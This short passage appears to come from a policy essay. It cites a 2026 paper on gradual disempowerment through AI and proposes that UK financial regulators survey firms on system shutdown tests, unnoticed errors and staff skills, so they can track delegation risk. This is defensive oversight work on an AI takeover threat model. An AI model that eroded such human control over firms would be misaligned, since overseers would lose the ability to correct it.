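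*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, and suggests following systems over time to detect it early. Without waiting for that definition, the Bank of England and the FCA, which survey firms about every two years, could ask how many important systems each firm has switched off in a test, how long its last serious error went unnoticed, and how many staff have recently done the work unaided. They could compare answers from 2028 and 2030 to see whether they got worse as firms delegated more.
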